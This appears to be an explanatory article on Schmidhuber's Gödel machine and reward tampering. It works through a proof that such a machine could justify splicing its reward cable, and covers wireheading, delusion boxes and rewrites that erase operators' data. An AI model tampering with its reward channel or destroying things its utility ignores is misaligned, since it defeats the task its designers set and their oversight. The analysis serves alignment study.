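# Reward tampering that a self-modifying agent can prove worthwhile

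## Self-rewriting agents and the proof they need before a rewrite

A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a computer program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. The machine needs this kind of self-reference to prove things about its own code. A rewrite counts as useful if it raises the value of a formula in the machine called the utility function. In the typical version, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), this formula adds up the reward that the machine can expect to receive over the rest of its life.

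Reward tampering means raising received reward by altering the machinery that produces or delivers it, instead of doing the task the designers meant to reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study when a reward-maximising agent has a reason to do this. In a footnote in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau remarked that the Gödel machine design would not stop an agent from feeding itself false inputs, but they gave no derivation. Whether a Gödel machine could prove that tampering is worthwhile depends on exactly what its utility function counts and what the machine may assume.

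### Agents, environments and reward

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that the vocabulary comes from, an agent chooses actions and the environment is everything that responds to them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe this exchange as a loop in which, at step $t$, the agent submits an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$. A policy is the rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. In reinforcement learning the percept has two parts, $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, an observation $o_t$ and a number $r_t$, called the reward signal.

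Taking reward now can reduce later reward, and the future is uncertain, so the usual goal is to maximize expected future reward, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, averaged over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of gasoline an hour, searches partly unknown terrain for hidden fuel depots, and earns reward in proportion to its lifetime. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one route has a 0.8 probability of leading to a depot, which would give the robot ten more hours of life, and that it otherwise gets two. The route's expected value is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 = 8.4$ hours, so the robot would choose it over a safe route that gives seven hours for certain.

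The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), counts anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. It includes the computation of reward, on the grounds that this computation defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This requirement is a modelling convention. It has to hold for the task to be well defined, but hardware does not automatically satisfy it.

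### The parts of the machine

Schmidhuber's machine runs on a computer whose single lifetime consists of discrete cycles $t = 1, 2, \ldots, T$, where $T$ need not be known in advance. The state $s(t)$ is a bit string containing everything changeable in the computer at cycle $t$, and $Env(t)$ is the state of the environment. A hardwired function $F$ computes each new state from the previous states of the computer and the environment: $s(t) = F(s(t-1), Env(t-1))$.

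Within the bit string, the variable *time* holds the cycle count, $x$ holds inputs from the environment, $y$ holds outputs (control signals for a robot, say), and $p$ holds the software. The initial code $p(1)$ includes a policy for dealing with the environment, $e(1)$, and a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites worth making. The initial policy can be any existing learning algorithm, good or bad. It shares the machine's running time with the proof searcher.

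1. The proof searcher tries out small programs, called proof techniques, that can read any part of $s$ and build up a proof line by line. It rations time by a prior probability $P(w)$ on each technique $w$: in phase $i$ it runs every technique with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps. Short techniques start with higher probability, so they get their turn early.
2. A technique can add a line to the proof only through a few fixed instructions. One appends an axiom. Another applies an inference rule to two earlier lines. A third copies the present contents of some stretch of memory into the proof as a time-stamped fact. An invalid inference has no way in.
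3. A separate instruction loads a candidate program into a variable called *switchprog*. This is the program that would carry out the rewrite.
4. An instruction named *check()* compares the last line of the proof with a fixed template, the target theorem. If the line fits and there is still time before the moment $t_1$ that it mentions, *check()* changes a single bit, *switchbit*, from 0 to 1, waits for $t_1$ to pass, and hands control to *switchprog*. Nothing else can flip that bit or start that program.
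5. The switchprog runs. It may overwrite all of $s$ apart from the parts reserved for the hardware, such as *time* and $x$. It may replace $p$ wholesale, proof searcher included.

The memory-copying instruction in step 2 lets the machine use what it observes, which it could hardly do without. But a line about $x$ records only which bits arrived in $x$, not whether they describe the world correctly. The proof must either derive their correctness from the axioms or avoid relying on it.

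### What the machine maximises

The template compares two values of the utility function, which in its typical form is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]. \tag{1}$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward input at cycle $\tau$, a real number stored in the state $s(\tau)$. The sum runs from the present cycle, which the machine can read off its own state, to the end of its life, so past reward is not counted. The end point $T$ can depend on what the machine does, so, as Schmidhuber points out, actions that extend the expected lifespan can count towards the total. The vertical bar means "given", so the expectation is conditional on the current state of the machine and environment.

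The remaining symbol, $E_\mu$, is the average under a probability distribution $\mu$ that describes how the environment reacts. The designers may not know $\mu$, so they supply a set $M$ of possible distributions that expresses everything they do know about it. $M$ can be very large, such as the set of all computable distributions, or it can contain just one distribution that describes a fully predictable environment.

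Equation (1) leaves open how a proof should handle an unknown $\mu$, and Schmidhuber's framework allows at least two approaches. The proof can establish its conclusion for every $\mu$ in $M$, or the axioms can weight the candidates, as with the Speed Prior he mentions, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. The choice matters because a rewrite that gains reward in most environments and loses it in a few can pass under a weighting but fail if the proof must hold for every $\mu$.

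Now look at the left side of equation (1). The utility function takes two arguments, $s$ and $Env$, so its value may depend on the environment itself. Equation (1) makes little use of this. $Env$ appears only behind the bar, where it helps to predict future rewards, and the thing it adds up is $r$ and nothing else. A designer could instead write

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} g(Env(\tau)) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right],$$

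where $g$ scores the state of the world, for example by the amount of fuel actually in the robot's tank. This variant is not in Schmidhuber's paper, but it fits his definition. The alternatives he does name are worst-case performance and reward per unit of time, and Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", with expected reward as an example. What the function takes as its input, received reward or world states or something else again, is its utility encoding. Equation (1) is one encoding among many.

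### Six kinds of axiom

The searcher needs premises to prove anything about $u$. The designers write these into $p(1)$ as an axiom set $\mathcal{A}$, which Schmidhuber sorts into six kinds.

| Kind of axiom | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How memory changes from one cycle to the next, apart from the inputs | The instruction pointer goes up by one each cycle unless it overflows or a jump bit reads 1 |
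| Reward | Which inputs count as reward or punishment, and what computing and acting cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 of $s$ read 11 |
| Environment | Which inputs the environment may return for given outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Arithmetic, probability, statistics, operations on bit strings | The probabilities of an event and of its absence add up to 1 |
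| Initial state | What memory held at cycle 1 | Bits 7 to 9 of $s(1)$ read 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Equation (1) |

Together these allow theorems about the machine's future. In Schmidhuber's example, if certain bits of the state and the input have certain values now, then under every $\mu$ in $M$ a particular input pattern has a probability above 998/1000 at some moment within the next 15,597 cycles. The axioms also describe the code that contains them. This apparent circularity is harmless because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

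Schmidhuber's reward example assumes that only external inputs can change bits 17 and 18. Under that assumption, the axiom assigns a value of 3 to a bit pattern in memory. Something else has to connect that pattern to good performance, such as an environment axiom or the good behaviour of whatever sends the input.

### The target theorem and what it guarantees

The template that *check()* looks for is this inequality:

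$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]. \tag{2}$$

The expression $s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1)$ is the state at time $t_1$ with the switch bit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. So the left side is the utility of starting the switchprog at $t_1$, and the right side is the utility of continuing to run the existing code. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking a proof and switching both take time.

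The right side of inequality (2) includes whatever rewrites the machine would find later, because the existing code contains the proof searcher. People tend to misread it as "never change anything". In one environment that Schmidhuber uses, the best policy is to press a lever over and over. Suppose a machine there has an initial policy that begins with a long unrewarded set-up phase, of which 400 cycles are left. Suppose also that 1,000 cycles remain in total, each press takes a cycle and earns 1, and the current switchprog needs 10 cycles to install a lever-pressing routine. (These numbers are again invented, and they ignore computing overhead.) Switching is worth 990, and sitting through the set-up is worth 600. But if the searcher would find another switchprog 3 cycles from now that needs only 5 cycles, running on is worth 992. Inequality (2) is then false, so a machine with true axioms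 will not find a proof of it and will keep searching, which earns it 2 more than switching now.

A proof of (2) only has to show which side is larger, without computing either. For example, the machine may be able to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed will save more time than the change takes to install, whatever the exact utilities are. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version with $\geq$ instead of $>$, under which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change does no harm.

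From (2) he derives the Global Optimality Theorem. Take any utility function $u$ that one can formalise, and assume that $\mathcal{A}$ is consistent. Then whenever the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved (2), the utility of starting that switchprog is higher than the utility of waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. In symbols, with $\mathcal{A} \vdash (2)$ for "$\mathcal{A}$ proves (2)":

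$$\mathcal{A} \text{ consistent and } \mathcal{A} \vdash (2) \;\Longrightarrow\; u_{\text{switch now}} > u_{\text{keep searching}}.$$

The right side of (2) already includes every alternative the searcher might still find, so a switchprog whose value exceeds the right side is better than waiting for those alternatives. The left side also includes later rewrites, because the value of switching now covers everything the rewritten machine goes on to do.

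Here, "globally optimal" refers to a comparison between rewriting now and waiting, given the machine's proof searcher and resources. The theorem does not guarantee that the new program is the best anyone could write.

The theorem also depends on its two premises, the first of which is $u$. Replacing $u$ with $-u$ gives an equally valid proof for a machine that minimizes its expected reward. No step of the argument refers to what the designers wanted, so the theorem does not show that $u$ matches their intentions. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly describes the machine's proof as one of improvement relative to a utility specification.

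The second premise is that the axioms are consistent. Every formula follows from a contradiction, including (2) for every candidate, so the agent would run the first switchprog with a finished proof, whatever it did. Consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware or the environment, and a valid proof can then lead the agent to accept a rewrite that actually lowers $u$.

A machine that waits for proofs will miss some rewrites that really are improvements, because their value is unprovable from $\mathcal{A}$ or because the proof is too long to find in time. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, define a gate as any procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed new program, and prove that no gate can accept all the real improvements and only those. Their proof builds a program that first runs the gate on itself, then fails if the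 gate accepted it and succeeds if the gate rejected it, so either verdict is wrong. Schmidhuber's machine errs on the side of rejecting rewrites, leaving its code unchanged until it has a proof. More recent work often gives up the proof to get something usable. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace it with a statistical certificate of improvement on a chosen measure. If a Gödel machine has not tampered with its reward, that may only be because it has not yet found a proof that tampering is worthwhile.

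### Policy, utility function and reward channel

An agent that "changes itself to get more reward" could be changing any of three things, and the literature gets confusing when papers conflate them.

One thing a self-modifying agent can change is its policy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues model this by writing each action as $a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$, where $\check{a}_t$ is what the agent does to the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose its next action. Their example is the Gödel machine, which changes its policy by rewriting its source code.

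The agent could also change its utility function. In their model, the action then becomes $a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$, and the agent's later selves choose by the new function. A Gödel machine can do this too, because the text of its utility axiom is part of $p$. Schmidhuber considered whether it might swap in a "bogus" function full of unfounded promises of reward. He answered that the swap itself needs a proof of (2) using the present $u$.

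The reward channel is everything between the event that should earn reward and the number the agent receives. For the fuel-hunting robot, this might be a meter that tracks its running time, a program that turns the reading into a reward, and the cable that carries the result to $x$. Everitt, Filan and colleagues state that subverting the reward or evidence from the environment is not self-modification in their sense. Their theorem about agents that leave their utility function alone does not cover an agent that keeps the function intact but changes the percept that goes into it.

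In a Gödel machine the first two of these live in the rewritable part of $s$, while most of the reward channel lies outside the computer. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) maps the machine's storage, separating what the hardware writes from what a switchprog may write. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conclude that the program cannot rewrite the reward stream that arrives from outside, although it can rewrite the text of its own axioms. This is true of direct writing, since a switchprog has no access to $x$. But a switchprog can still influence $x$ indirectly by installing a new policy, whose outputs through $y$ act on the environment that fills $x$. How much of the reward channel $y$ can affect depends on the robot and its surroundings, and the ban on writing to $x$ does not limit it.

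Tampering with the channel takes two forms. Seizing the reward signal means taking control of the source or register that produces the reward. Ring and Orseau give the example of an agent "reprogramming the hardware that metes out its reward". Spoofing the reward signal means feeding the agent false inputs that read as reward while the true source is unchanged. Ring and Orseau model this with the delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its inputs before it receives them.

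Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make a similar distinction. The intended reward would encourage the task the designers have in mind, and the observed reward is the one the agent receives. An agent can make the two differ by interfering with the program that computes reward, or with the feedback that trains that program, which is close to seizing. It can also interfere with the program's information about the world, and they put the delusion box in this category. This second category matches spoofing less closely. A reward program given a doctored meter reading computes its reward correctly from bad data, whereas a delusion box can replace the computed reward before it reaches the agent.

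An agent can earn undeserved reward without tampering. In an example from Ring and Orseau, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon learns to drive in circles. Its designers chose a poor reward, and the channel transmitted it accurately. The fuel-hunting robot would be seizing its reward if it rewired the running-time meter to count double, and anyone who read the meter would see the inflated figure. It would be spoofing if it instead spliced a false signal into the cable, in which case the meter would still show the true time but $x$ would contain the wrong number.

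## A Gödel machine paid through an input register

A Gödel machine with equation (1) as its utility function evaluates a rewrite by the reward that will arrive in its memory afterwards. If the machine can act on whatever sends that reward, a rewrite that installs a tampering policy can satisfy inequality (2), and the machine will then run that rewrite. The proof below uses Schmidhuber's definitions but is not from his papers, and its numbers are invented.

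### A reward axiom that counts bits

In full, Schmidhuber's example axiom for bits 17 and 18 of the state, written $s_{17:18}$, reads

$$\forall t_1 \forall t_2 : \big[(t_1 < t_2) \land (t_1 \geq 1) \land (t_2 \leq T) \land (s_{17:18}(t_2) = 11)\big] \rightarrow \big[R(t_1, t_2) = R(t_1, t_2 - 1) + 3\big],$$

where $R(t_1, t_2)$ is the total reward between cycles $t_1$ and $t_2$. Three of the conditions before the arrow only keep the times in order and within the machine's life. The fourth is that the two bits read 11 at cycle $t_2$. Whenever they do, the total goes up by 3.

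The formula does not mention the environment, the machine's outputs or anything else about how the bits came to be set. The fuel-hunting robot might spend the next hundred cycles driving towards a depot while its running-time meter sends 11 on every cycle. Or it might spend them parked, with a signal generator that it has spliced into the meter's cable sending 11 on every cycle. The axiom gives a total of 300 in both cases. That total is correct even for the parked robot, because the axiom defines what counts as reward.

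The reward axioms also deduct reward for computing and acting, which could make tampering less worthwhile. If moving an arm loses 0.1 reward a cycle, twenty cycles of rewiring lose 2, little compared with hundreds of cycles of full reward. The designers could make the deduction for tampering large enough to deter it, but they would first have to specify which outputs count as tampering.

### What the proof has to establish

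Only external inputs can change the bits, so to prove that tampering is worthwhile, the machine needs a sequence of outputs $y$ that leads the environment to send 11 whether or not the machine does its task. The design puts few limits on what those outputs may do. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a life of 100 years proves that it will collect more total reward if it spends 10 of them building itself faster hardware from the physical resources around it. A machine that can do this can probably also reach the cable that carries its inputs. As with tampering, the machine in the example spends time on preparation and then collects reward at a higher rate.

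The proof also needs a lower bound on the plan's chance of success that holds for every environment in $M$. Schmidhuber's sample theorem about future inputs shows that the axioms can yield such bounds. It predicts a bit pattern in $x$ at a single moment, whatever causes it, with probability above 998/1000 under every $\mu$ in $M$. A tampering proof would need a stronger theorem, in which the bits stay at 11 for a long stretch and the probability is conditional on the machine following its new policy.

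The plan must have time to pay for itself. Suppose that $N$ steps remain, that tampering takes $k$ unpaid steps and then pays 1 a step with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing, and that honest work earns $h$ a step. Tampering now is worth $q(N-k)$ and never tampering is worth $hN$. If $q$ is greater than $h$, tampering comes out ahead when

$$N > \frac{qk}{q-h}.$$

If $q$ is no greater than $h$, tampering never pays, however long the machine lives.

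These premises give a lower bound on the left side of inequality (2). A proof of (2) also needs an upper bound on the right side, and that bound must hold for anything the proof searcher might find later, including better ways to tamper.

### A worked proof

We rescale the reward axiom so that 11 is worth 1 and any other pattern is worth 0, which doesn't change which side of (2) is larger. Suppose that 1,000 steps remain and that honest work produces 11 on 60% of them, for an average reward of 0.6 a step. The candidate switchprog installs a tampering policy that takes 20 steps to set up, with no reward during those steps. After that, there is a 95% chance that the bits read 11 on every remaining step and a 5% chance that they never read 11 again.

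The proof runs as follows.

1. The hardware and initial-state axioms, together with what the machine has copied from its own memory, imply that if *switchbit* is 1 at time $t_1$, the switchprog installs the tampering policy and the policy sends its outputs through $y$.
2. The environment axioms imply that, under every $\mu$ in $M$, these outputs have at least a 0.95 chance of holding the two bits at 11 from step 21 to step 1,000.
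3. By the reward axiom, each of those 980 steps adds 1 to the total.
4. By the utility axiom and the ordinary rules for expectations, the left side of (2) is at least $0.95 \times 980 = 931$.
5. The environment axioms also imply that honest work never averages more than 0.6 a step, and that no way of tampering takes fewer than 20 steps or works with a probability above 0.95. The existing policy is honest, so the unchanged machine cannot start to tamper until at least one step later. Whatever it goes on to do, it can expect at most $0.6 + 0.95 \times 979 = 930.65$.
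6. Since $931 > 930.65$, inequality (2) holds, and *check()* hands control to the switchprog.

A machine that never tampered would earn $0.6 \times 1{,}000 = 600$. The rewrite is worth 331 more than that, but it passes the test by only 0.35 because (2) compares switching now with the best outcome of waiting, which in this example comes from tampering one step later.

Every line of the proof is true. The machine has correctly predicted which bits will arrive and added them up, so better reasoning would not make it reject the rewrite.

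By the formula for $N$, this plan beats honest work only if at least 55 steps remain. With 55 left, tampering is worth 33.25 and honest work 33, but with 54 left they are worth 32.3 and 32.4. The plan would also lose to a good enough honest policy. One that averaged 0.94 a step would earn 940 over the 1,000 steps, so a proof searcher with true axioms could not show that this plan improves on it. A machine gains the most from tampering when its task is hard, because it then earns well below the maximum by honest work.

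The result also depends on whether the 0.95 is the chance of success within each environment, as in the proof, or a weight on one of several possible environments. Suppose the machine does not know which of two predictable environments it is in. In the first, which has a weight of 0.95 in the axioms, the cable is accessible and tampering always works. In the second, which has a weight of 0.05, touching the cable trips a breaker and ends all reward. If the proof must hold for every $\mu$ in $M$, the machine cannot prove the rewrite worthwhile, because in the second environment the rewrite is worth 0 and honest work is worth 600. If the axioms average over the two environments, the rewrite is worth 931 again.

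So requiring a proof that covers every environment gives some protection against tampering, but it also hinders legitimate improvement. Suppose $M$ contains every computable environment consistent with the machine's past. Then for any rewrite that changes the machine's outputs, $M$ includes an environment that stops giving reward as soon as those outputs change, so no such rewrite can be proved worthwhile. Designers who want the machine to improve at its task have to narrow $M$ or weight its environments, and either change can also make tampering provably worthwhile.

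### The best tampering plan and when to start it

Line 5 of the proof assumed that no method of tampering works more than 95% of the time. Suppose now that the searcher might find a method that also takes 20 steps but works with probability 0.99. If it finds this method $d$ steps from now, and the machine works honestly until then, waiting is worth

$$0.6d + 0.99(980 - d) = 970.2 - 0.39d.$$

This is more than 931 only if $d$ is below about 100.5.

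| Course of action | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Tamper now, 0.95 chance of success | 931 |
| Use the same method one step later | 930.65 |
| Wait 50 steps for the 0.99 method | 950.7 |
| Wait 100 steps for the 0.99 method | 931.2 |
| Wait 101 steps for the 0.99 method | 930.81 |
| Never tamper | 600 |

If the 0.99 method is 50 steps away, inequality (2) is false for the 0.95 method, so a machine with true axioms will not prove it. The machine will keep searching and tamper later using the 0.99 method.

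Without an upper bound on how well tampering can work, the machine has to prove that its searcher will not find something much better soon. The proof only has to cover the next 172 steps. A flawless alternative, with no set-up time and full reward on every step from the moment the machine adopts it, is worth at most $0.6d + (1{,}000 - d) = 1{,}000 - 0.4d$ if it arrives $d$ steps from now, which falls below 931 at $d = 173$. The axioms describe the proof searcher's code and how it rations its time, so the machine can at least state the question formally.

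Suppose that tampering has only a 0.65 chance of working. The plan is then worth 637, which is still more than the 600 for honest work. But if the searcher would find the 0.95 method within the next 839 steps, waiting is worth more than 637, and the machine cannot validly prove that it should go ahead with the 0.65 plan.

The Global Optimality Theorem implies that when the machine tampers based on a proof from true axioms, tampering now is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The theorem therefore keeps the machine from tampering too early or by an inferior method, but it doesn't prevent tampering, because honest work is one of the alternatives compared and scores only 600.

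### The lever and the bogus utility function

Schmidhuber uses his lever-pressing example to show that target theorems can be easy to prove. The machine's initial policy is AIXI(t,l), a time-limited version of Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. Before acting, AIXI(t,l) examines every proof up to some length $L$, which takes on the order of $L \cdot 2^L$ steps, or about $5.6 \times 10^{16}$ for $L = 50$. With a simple axiom set, the machine can quickly prove that it should stop this unrewarded search and start pressing the lever.

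A proof that favors "hold the spliced cable at 11" has the same form as one that favors "press the lever". The designers meant the machine to press the lever and not to touch the cable, but none of the axioms states that difference. Schmidhuber describes a similar case in a list of possible self-improvements. In some "uninteresting environments", he writes, a machine gets the most reward by forever repeating "the same pleasure center-activating action", and it may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He presents that action as the machine's assigned task, but an interesting environment can also become uninteresting in this sense if the machine can reach its reward channel.

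The phrase recalls a 1950s experiment described in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014). James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in a reward area of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that delivered a small current. The rats pressed it without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost interest in food and water, which eventually killed them. The experiment gave rise to the term "wireheading" for triggering a reward system directly.

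The machine could also cheat by replacing its utility function with a "bogus" one that predicts reward without grounds. Schmidhuber answered that the machine could make this swap only if it was worthwhile under the present utility function.

His answer is right. Suppose the bogus function assigns a million points to the next step whatever happens, and that a machine guided by it would sit idle and receive nothing. Both sides of (2) use the present function, which adds up only the reward that actually arrives, so the million points don't count. The left side is then 0 and the right side is at least 600, so true axioms cannot yield the proof. The same argument holds for any utility function the designers might choose, because the machine always uses its current function to evaluate a proposed replacement.

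Tampering gets past this defence because it doesn't change the utility function. The machine in the worked proof uses equation (1) before, during and after the rewrite, and tampering raises $r$, the quantity that equation (1) sums. The bogus function's high values are unfounded because no reward ever arrives to match them. A machine that tampers successfully does receive its reward, and equation (1) does not test whether that reward was deserved.

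Replacing the present utility function can score higher even under that function, if the replacement helps with tampering. Suppose a simpler function, which scores only whether the cable reads 11, would save computation and cut the set-up from 20 steps to 19. Tampering with this function installed is worth $0.95 \times 981 = 931.95$, which is 0.95 more than without it, so Equation (1) favours the swap.

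Yampolskiy lists Schmidhuber's answer among arguments that sufficiently rational agents will choose not to wirehead, a conclusion he rejects. His main objection is that no agent can predict the effects of its self-modifications perfectly. An agent that judged them with 99% accuracy would get one in a hundred wrong, and a machine that made trillions of decisions a second would make a mistake almost at once. This objection is weak against a Gödel machine, which acts on proofs, so its errors would come from false axioms or faulty hardware and not from an accepted 1% error rate on each decision. Schmidhuber does concede that all physical hardware is error-prone, and he suggests that a realistic version should work with statements that hold only with some probability. But the worked proof shows that even a machine with true axioms and perfect hardware can have reason to tamper. Schmidhuber's answer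 does not belong on Yampolskiy's list, because it concerns changes to the utility function, and the machine can wirehead without changing that function.

### Rewrites that the utility function ignores

Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem uses $\geq$ in place of $>$, so the machine only has to prove that a change does not lower $u$. It may therefore destroy anything that has no effect on $u$.

Suppose the fuel-hunting robot stores a survey of the terrain for its operators. Its own policy never reads the survey, and erasing it would use only cycles that would otherwise be idle, so both sides of the inequality are equal. The strict theorem gives the machine no grounds to erase the survey, but under the relaxed theorem the machine erases it once it finds a proof. That proof may be short, because it only has to show that no future reward depends on those bits. The relaxed theorem also permits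 needless damage outside the computer. If two routes to a depot earn the same reward and one runs through the operators' vegetable garden, the machine can switch to that one.

The strict theorem protects such things only if destroying them brings no benefit. If erasing the survey freed memory and saved the machine a single step without reward over its remaining life, the left side would be larger and the erasure would satisfy either version of the theorem.

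The two versions differ most after the machine has tampered successfully. Suppose it can prove that the bits will now read 11 on every remaining step. It already receives the maximum, so no rewrite can be strictly better, and a machine with the strict theorem makes no more changes. Under the relaxed theorem, every rewrite that keeps the bits at 11 is a tie and is therefore allowed. The machine could keep rewriting itself indefinitely, and the theorem would constrain only what the new programs do to those two bits.

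### Whether the machine could find the proof

This assumes that the proof exists and that the searcher finds it in time. Schmidhuber notes that some combinations of environment and utility function make it impossible to prove any target theorem. A real Gödel machine might therefore never prove that tampering is worthwhile.

One reason might be that its axioms are too weak. But Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), points out that the axioms must be strong enough to prove target theorems, since otherwise the machine would never improve. To justify a rewrite that raised the robot's reward from 0.6 to 0.8 a step without tampering, the machine would need the same kinds of premises as for the tampering rewrite, including facts about how outputs through $y$ affect the bits that come back through $x$. Axioms too weak to supply any such facts would prevent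 both rewrites.

If the designers leave everything about the cable out of the axioms, the machine may still be able to find out for itself. Schmidhuber notes that it can prove that an experiment is worthwhile, and it can copy the observed result into a proof as a fact. Suppose the axioms give equal weight to two possibilities, that tampering always works and that any attempt ends all reward. Tampering at once is worth $0.5 \times 980 = 490$, which is less than the 600 from honest work, so the machine does not try it. Now suppose a harmless test takes 10 steps without reward and reveals which possibility is true. After the test the machine either tampers, for 970, or works honestly for the remaining 990 steps, for 594. The average is 782, so the machine can justify running the test, and then tampering if the test shows that it works.

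Rice's theorem does not rule out the tampering proof. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber points out that this concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. The tampering proof is about a single program over 1,000 steps.

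Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that a Gödel machine may be unable to prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of the necessary strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot rule out that its axioms contain a contradiction. If they did, the unchanged machine might later accept any policy, which could by luck be the best one. The machine would therefore have no proof that acting now is better.

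This is a challenge to line 5 of the worked proof, which sets an upper bound on the value of waiting. The bound holds in that example because it follows from what the environment allows, so it covers any policy that the unchanged machine might later accept, for good reasons or bad. Even a machine that found the best possible policy would start it one step late and lose 0.35 through the delay. If the machine cannot show that its plan is the best available, it needs the other argument, that nothing better will turn up within 172 steps. For that, it can bound how soon another proof can finish without showing that the proof will be sound. The difficulty that Fallenstein and Soares describe therefore remains for many rewrites, but there is an exception when the machine can prove that delay would reduce its reward, and tampering can be such a case.

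Fallenstein and Soares also describe a difficulty with the left side of (2), which they call the Löbian obstacle. One way to justify a successor that will go on accepting proofs in the same theory is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem blocks this argument, because a theory that proves "if I can prove this statement, it is true" can already prove the statement itself. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is a serious problem for a rewrite that keeps a working proof searcher. A rewrite can avoid it by installing a fixed routine that accepts no further proofs, whether that routine tampers by holding the bits at 11 or honestly presses a lever. But a machine that is supposed to keep improving at a hard task cannot rely on a fixed routine, so the obstacle may do more to prevent honest self-improvement than to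 prevent tampering.

One partial solution they discuss gives each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor. A machine that starts seven levels up can then rewrite itself only seven times, which they consider unsatisfactory, but one rewrite is enough for it to tamper.

Another result in their paper concerns an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually presses a certain button. If the agent trusts its own future reasoning too much, it can always conclude that it will press the button later, and so it never does. A Gödel machine with equation (1) has no reason to put off tampering forever in this way. The agent does not care when the button is pressed, whereas the machine in the worked proof loses 0.35 with each step of delay.

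Limited time is the best reason to doubt that the machine would find the proof. In phase $i$, the searcher runs each proof technique $w$ for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps, and the whole phase takes at most about $2^i$ steps. Suppose a 20-bit technique, with $P(w) = 2^{-20}$, produces the tampering proof after a million steps. It first gets enough time in phase 40, and the search up to the end of that phase takes fewer than $2^{41}$ steps, or about 37 minutes at a billion steps a second. If the technique were 60 bits long, the search could take up to $2^{81}$ steps, or about 77 million years. Whether the machine tampers within its lifetime can therefore depend on how short a program can generate the proof, and nobody has worked that out for a realistic axiom set.

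Past success can shorten the search. In an optional extension, Schmidhuber has the machine store every proof technique that has led to a rewrite, provided the rewrite left the searcher in place. The machine then spends half of its search time on new techniques that begin with the most recently stored one. If the first 40 bits of the 60-bit technique repeat one that the machine has already used to justify an honest improvement, only 20 bits are new, and the search takes up to about 73 minutes. Such an overlap is plausible because both proofs have to trace how a new policy's outputs lead to bits in the input register and how the reward axiom counts them.

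## An agent that can program its own inputs: the delusion box

The tampering plan in the worked proof took 20 steps of rewiring and had a 5% chance of failing. In 2011 Ring and Orseau studied an easier case, in which an agent can pass all its inputs through a program it writes itself before perceiving them. This "delusion box" removes the practical obstacles to spoofing, so the remaining question is which agents would want to do it. Ring and Orseau answer this for agents that act on their beliefs. A Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself, so their answer does not carry over directly.

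### The box and its program

The model divides the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, which for the fuel-hunting robot includes the terrain, the depots and the running-time meter. At each step it sends out an observation $o^e_t$. The box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and a function $d$ determines what the agent actually receives:

$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t).$$

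The agent chooses this function. Each of its actions is a pair $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box to run and $a^e_t$ is the agent's action in the inner environment. At the start, the box runs the identity function, which leaves every observation unchanged.

The robot might send the box a program that leaves the camera image alone and replaces the meter reading with the highest possible value, or one that discards everything and outputs zeros. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to the program, so an operator cannot inspect it and penalise the robot for it. The operator could still notice that the robot has stopped looking for fuel. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a narrower function of the same kind that changes only the reward.

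The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored, and that $P(DB)$, its estimated probability that the environment contains a delusion box, is high enough for each argument to hold.

### Four agents with different utility functions

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that share one decision rule. The agent starts with a prior $\rho$, which gives a weight to every program that might be its environment. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, it keeps the programs that would have produced those observations and picks the action with the highest expected value under them:

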